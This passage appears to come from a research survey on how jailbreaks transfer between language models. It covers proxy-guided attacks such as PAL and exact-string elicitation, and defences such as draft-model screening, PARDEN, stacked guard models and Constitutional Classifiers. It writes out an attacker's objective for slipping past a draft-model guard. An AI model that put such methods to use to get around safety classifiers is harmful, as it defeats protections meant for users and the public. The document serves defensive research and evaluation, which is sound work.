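Zhang and colleagues used prompts from only one kind of attack, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that an outsider can distil a model's "core security logic". The proxy may have learned only which outlines best obscure a question, and the study does not compare it with simpler cues such as an outline's length.

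### Letting the target choose

If a proxy can't reliably predict what the target will refuse, an attacker with enough access can use the target's responses to correct it. In *PAL*, the attacker uses an unaltered Vicuna to generate changes to a suffix and narrow them down, then chooses among the remaining candidates by how likely each makes the target to begin with an agreeable opening. The attacker can also train Vicuna on the target's responses during the search.

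Sitawarin and colleagues tested the attack with and without this training, which makes theirs the cleanest test of adaptation among the four studies. Two of them read the replies and counted only those that would help someone carry out the request:

| | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random suggestions, no proxy | 26% | – | – |
| Vicuna as the proxy | 48% | 78% | 70% |
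| Vicuna trained during the search | 42% | 84% | 74% |

With 50 requests per target, training the proxy led to three fewer successes on Llama 2, three more on one version of GPT-3.5, and two more on the other. Differences this small could be due to chance. Using a proxy instead of none added 11 successes on Llama 2.

Adaptation probably mattered less here because the proxy only had to include a good candidate in its shortlist, and the target's responses filtered out its mistakes. The choice of proxy can still matter. Hayase and colleagues ran a similar attack between different sizes of Vicuna, also using the target to select from the proxy's candidates. The 13-billion-parameter model was a good proxy for the 33-billion one but a poor proxy for the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model was a poor proxy for both larger models.

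PAL needs the target's token probabilities or a way to infer them. When a service returns only text, Sitawarin and colleagues suggest scoring the reply instead, for example by sentence similarity, which brings back the problems of similarity scores.

### When the attacker wants one particular text

Even a well-matched proxy may only help an attacker predict whether the target will comply. Getting the target to produce a specified text is harder, and Hayase and colleagues argue that transfer alone rarely achieves it. They instead queried GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model rather than a chat model, and tried to make it output each of 574 harmful strings exactly.

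The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for up to ten cents each and 86.0% for up to twenty, compared with 28% from the starting prompt alone. The proxy was Mistral 7B without safety training, which would have been useless as the source model in an ordinary transfer attack. It worked here because it only had to estimate which prompts made the string more probable.

The attack produced 97.9% of strings with 20 tokens or fewer, but a much smaller share of longer strings until the researchers allowed a longer prompt and a larger budget. A reference answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so reproducing one exactly would be much harder than anything in this test.

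Attacks such as RLbreaker don't need an exact copy, but they need the target's replies during the search. In a pure transfer attack, once the target starts to answer, nothing steers it toward the proxy's version.

An attack can succeed without producing the reply it was optimized for, even when the target's responses guide the search. In PAL, only six of the 37 successes on the later version of GPT-3.5 began with the exact opening the attack was meant to produce. Angell and colleagues came closer to testing whether a longer answer carries over to the target, because they optimized their GCG suffixes to produce answers the proxy had written. But they scored the target's replies for harmfulness and helpfulness, not for how closely they resembled the proxy's answers.

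## How defenders use transfer between models

If jailbreaks made for a large model also tend to work on a small one, defenders can use the small model to test suspicious prompts with little compute. They can also make transfer fail by adding a component that the attacker's proxy model lacks.

### Trying the prompt on a small model first

A safeguard model that reads only the prompt can miss a jailbreak whose wording looks harmless. Reading the answer as well makes the harm easier to see, but the large model has to write that answer first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, get the answers from a much smaller model instead:

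1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
2. The safeguard model Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt with each answer and labels the pair safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning.
3. If more than 15% of the answers (at least four of the 20) raise a warning, the system refuses the prompt.
4. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model, whose answer gets no further check.

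The user never sees the draft answers, so their quality hardly matters. The draft models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, are each well under 1% of the size of Llama 3 70B, the model they helped protect.

The researchers first measured how often jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones. For GCG, the rate reached 88% for some pairs but was much lower for others. For AutoDAN, it peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%. The rate also depended on the large model. Prompts about violence made for Llama 3 or Phi-3 transferred to the two draft models 70% to 90% of the time, while those made for Qwen often transferred less than 20% of the time.

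The study doesn't report how often the small models gave unsafe answers to the same requests without an attack. OPT-125M has no safety training, so it may continue a harmful request whether or not the prompt contains a jailbreak. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of a shared vulnerability, but this doesn't undermine the defence, because the output of a model that refuses nothing can still reveal what a prompt is meant to elicit.

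The safeguard can block an attack even if only some of the draft answers are unsafe. Suppose it checks 20 answers to an attack, and each is unsafe with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Blocking the prompt when at least four answers are unsafe would stop the attack 59% of the time, and blocking it after a single unsafe answer would raise this to 99%. But if the safeguard wrongly flags 1% of the answers to harmless prompts, the single-answer rule would block 18% of those prompts, while the four-answer rule would block almost none. Cai and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their tests.

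#### Detection, false alarms and cost

With OPT-125M as the draft model, the system missed 32% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when given only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN, whose prompts transferred less well.

The system missed 17% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when reading the large model's own answers. The standard deviation was 45%, and the improvement was consistent only for Llama 3, so the system probably did worse in some other cases. The comparison may also be unfair, because the paper counts a guard as failing whenever it lets an attack prompt through, even if the large model refuses it. A guard that correctly labels that refusal as safe would therefore be counted as missing an attack.

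All three set-ups passed about 98% of harmless prompts. However, the appendix gives 95% for the draft-model system at a threshold of 20%, and a lower threshold should block more harmless prompts, so the pass rate at 15% may be below 98%. The harmless prompts were general writing and reasoning tasks, and harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

The system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard that read only the prompt. Waiting for the large model's full answer took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than 334 seconds with Qwen. These figures overstate the system's advantage over a guard that reads the answer as the model writes it, because such a guard could stop much sooner.

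#### When the small model is a poor stand-in

If the draft model refuses an attack prompt that the large model would answer, this defence can catch the attack by counting the refusal as a warning. The same rule causes a false alarm whenever the draft model refuses a harmless prompt. If the draft model declines by giving general advice, the system may not recognise the refusal, and the safeguard will probably label the advice safe.

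Misunderstanding by the small model is harder to fix. If it answers an encoded request with nonsense, the safeguard detects nothing unsafe, and the system passes the prompt to a large model that may be able to read it. The reported averages cover only GCG and AutoDAN, which don't rely on encoding, so they don't show how often this would happen.

An attacker who knows about the draft model could also look for prompts that work on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues write this goal as a loss to minimise:

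loss = −log p(large model gives the harmful answer) + λ × log p(draft model gives it)

The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding the draft model. The researchers argue that such a search would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not run one. Their argument also applies mainly to searches that use gradients, because an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language doesn't need the models to share a vocabulary.

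### Asking a model to repeat an answer

*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) checks a model's answer instead of the prompt. It gives the answer back to the model and asks the model to repeat it. A safety-trained model will usually repeat a bread recipe but refuse to repeat instructions for a crime, even if a jailbreak just got it to write them. If the BLEU score, which measures text overlap, between the answer and the copy is below a threshold, PARDEN treats the answer as harmful.

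BLEU suits this task better than it suits comparing free answers, because a request for a copy has only one correct answer. The earlier example, "mix the flour and water then bake for one hour", scores 1 if the model copies it exactly. If the model changes the last word to "day", the four precisions are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, and BLEU is still 0.88, well above the 0.52 for the refusal that quoted part of the recipe. The paraphrase's score of 0 is reasonable here, because the model was asked for a copy.

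In the experiments, BLEU averaged 0.95 for harmless answers and 0.44 for harmful ones. Copying only the first 60 tokens worked slightly better than copying the whole answer, because small errors build up in long copies. It also limits the compute needed.

The model that makes the copy need not be the one that wrote the answer. The table shows how often each method flagged harmless answers when its threshold was set to catch 90% of harmful ones. The alternative to copying was to ask the same model whether the answer was harmful:

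| Model that wrote the answers | Model that checked them | False alarms when classifying | False alarms when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral | Llama 2 | 66.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 | Mistral | 82.0% | 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 94.8% | 100% |

Llama 2 could check answers from Mistral, which had little safety training, but Mistral did not work as a checker. It copied both harmful and harmless text, so a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful answers also flagged every harmless one. The checker's refusal behaviour therefore matters more than its similarity to the target.

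The checker also never receives the attacker's prompt, so a suffix that kept the target from refusing has no direct effect on the checker. To influence the checker, the attacker would have to get the target to include text in its answer that affects it. PARDEN can still miss text that is harmful only because of how someone will use it, such as a fake product review.

PARDEN explains its advantage by arguing that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, not to classify text. This may be less true of newer models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't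 show how often either was right.

### Filters the attacker never practised on

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured how much separate safeguards weaken attacks that were not developed against them. They chose attacks that succeeded on unguarded models, then added the safeguards. Llama Guard on the output cut success rates by an average of 67.0%, and another safeguard model, WildGuard, cut them by 70.8%. Using both cut them by 83.7%.

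If the two guards had missed attacks independently, the combined reduction would have been about 90% (1 − 0.330 × 0.292). The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that attacks that get past one guard are more likely to get past the other. When safeguards share weaknesses in this way, a second one adds less protection than its separate score implies.

Adding more guards also causes more false alarms. On GPT-5.4-mini, the most protective combination stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also rejected 7.6% of harmless prompts chosen to sound risky. A lighter pair of guards stopped 90.4% of those attacks and rejected 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

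These attacks had not been adapted to the guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by letting people attack the guarded system directly. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In over 3,000 hours of attempts on a prototype, no participant found a single jailbreak that got all ten forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

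The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the new version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public demonstration with 339 participants, four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

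The defenders in the demonstration also used an unguarded model as a reference. An automatic grader compared each answer with that model's answer and told participants whether the two shared enough detail. Anthropic points out that this feedback made the attackers' task easier, because a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked.

#### The next generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, since an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. They replaced the pair with classifiers that read the whole exchange, then reduced computation by running the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. The final version screens traffic with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations.

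The table counts an attack as a serious weakness if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
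| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found few serious weaknesses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. The comparison is also weaker because the systems guarded different models. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

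The probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than two such classifiers' errors did with each other, so adding a classifier to the probe improved detection more than combining two classifiers. Defenders benefit when attacks transfer poorly between the parts of their system.

Two products built on the same model can refuse differently because their safeguards differ. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to block fewer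 harmless questions, which cut biology blocks by about 85%. A transfer result for a hosted model may therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

### What a transfer test should report

Anyone reporting a transfer test should give the versions of both models, any safeguards, and the date along with the success rate. They should also say whether the prompts stayed fixed or were repeatedly adapted to the target's replies.

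**Plain requests.** These need as many attempts as the attack gets. Luo and Han repeated plain requests and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked:

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, 5 attempts | 58% | 4% | 5% |
| Plain requests, 80 attempts | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| GPTFUZZER, 80 attempts | 73% | 39% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM, 80 attempts | 91% | 81% | 12% |

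Compared with five plain attempts, both attacks seem to work on Vicuna. With equal attempts, both did worse than simply asking again.

If a test draws several samples per prompt, the report should also say whether the success rate is an average over the samples or counts a request as a success if any one sample works. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many published comparisons are between quantities that measure different things.

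Transfer between two models needs to be measured in both directions. RLbreaker's results for Llama 2 and Vicuna showed that the result in one direction can't be used for the other. Each direction also needs its own plain-request rate.

**The judge and its errors.** Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a dedicated classifier recognised 97% of harmful replies, while three general language models recognised between 6% and 65%. Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision corrects only for false positives. If researchers also know its recall (the share of real successes it accepts), they can estimate:

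true success rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Defenders need to measure a judge's precision separately on each model. Suppose a judge accepts every real success and 10% of failures. If half of the source model's replies are real successes, 91% of the replies the judge accepts are real successes. If only 5% of the target model's replies are real successes, that figure falls to 34%, even though the judge's error rates are the same. Using the source's precision for both models would make the attack seem to transfer better than it does.

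A long search tends to find replies that score higher than they deserve on the measure it optimizes. If an attack used cosine similarity to a proxy's answer to guide its search, researchers should count successes with human labels or a judge not used in the search.
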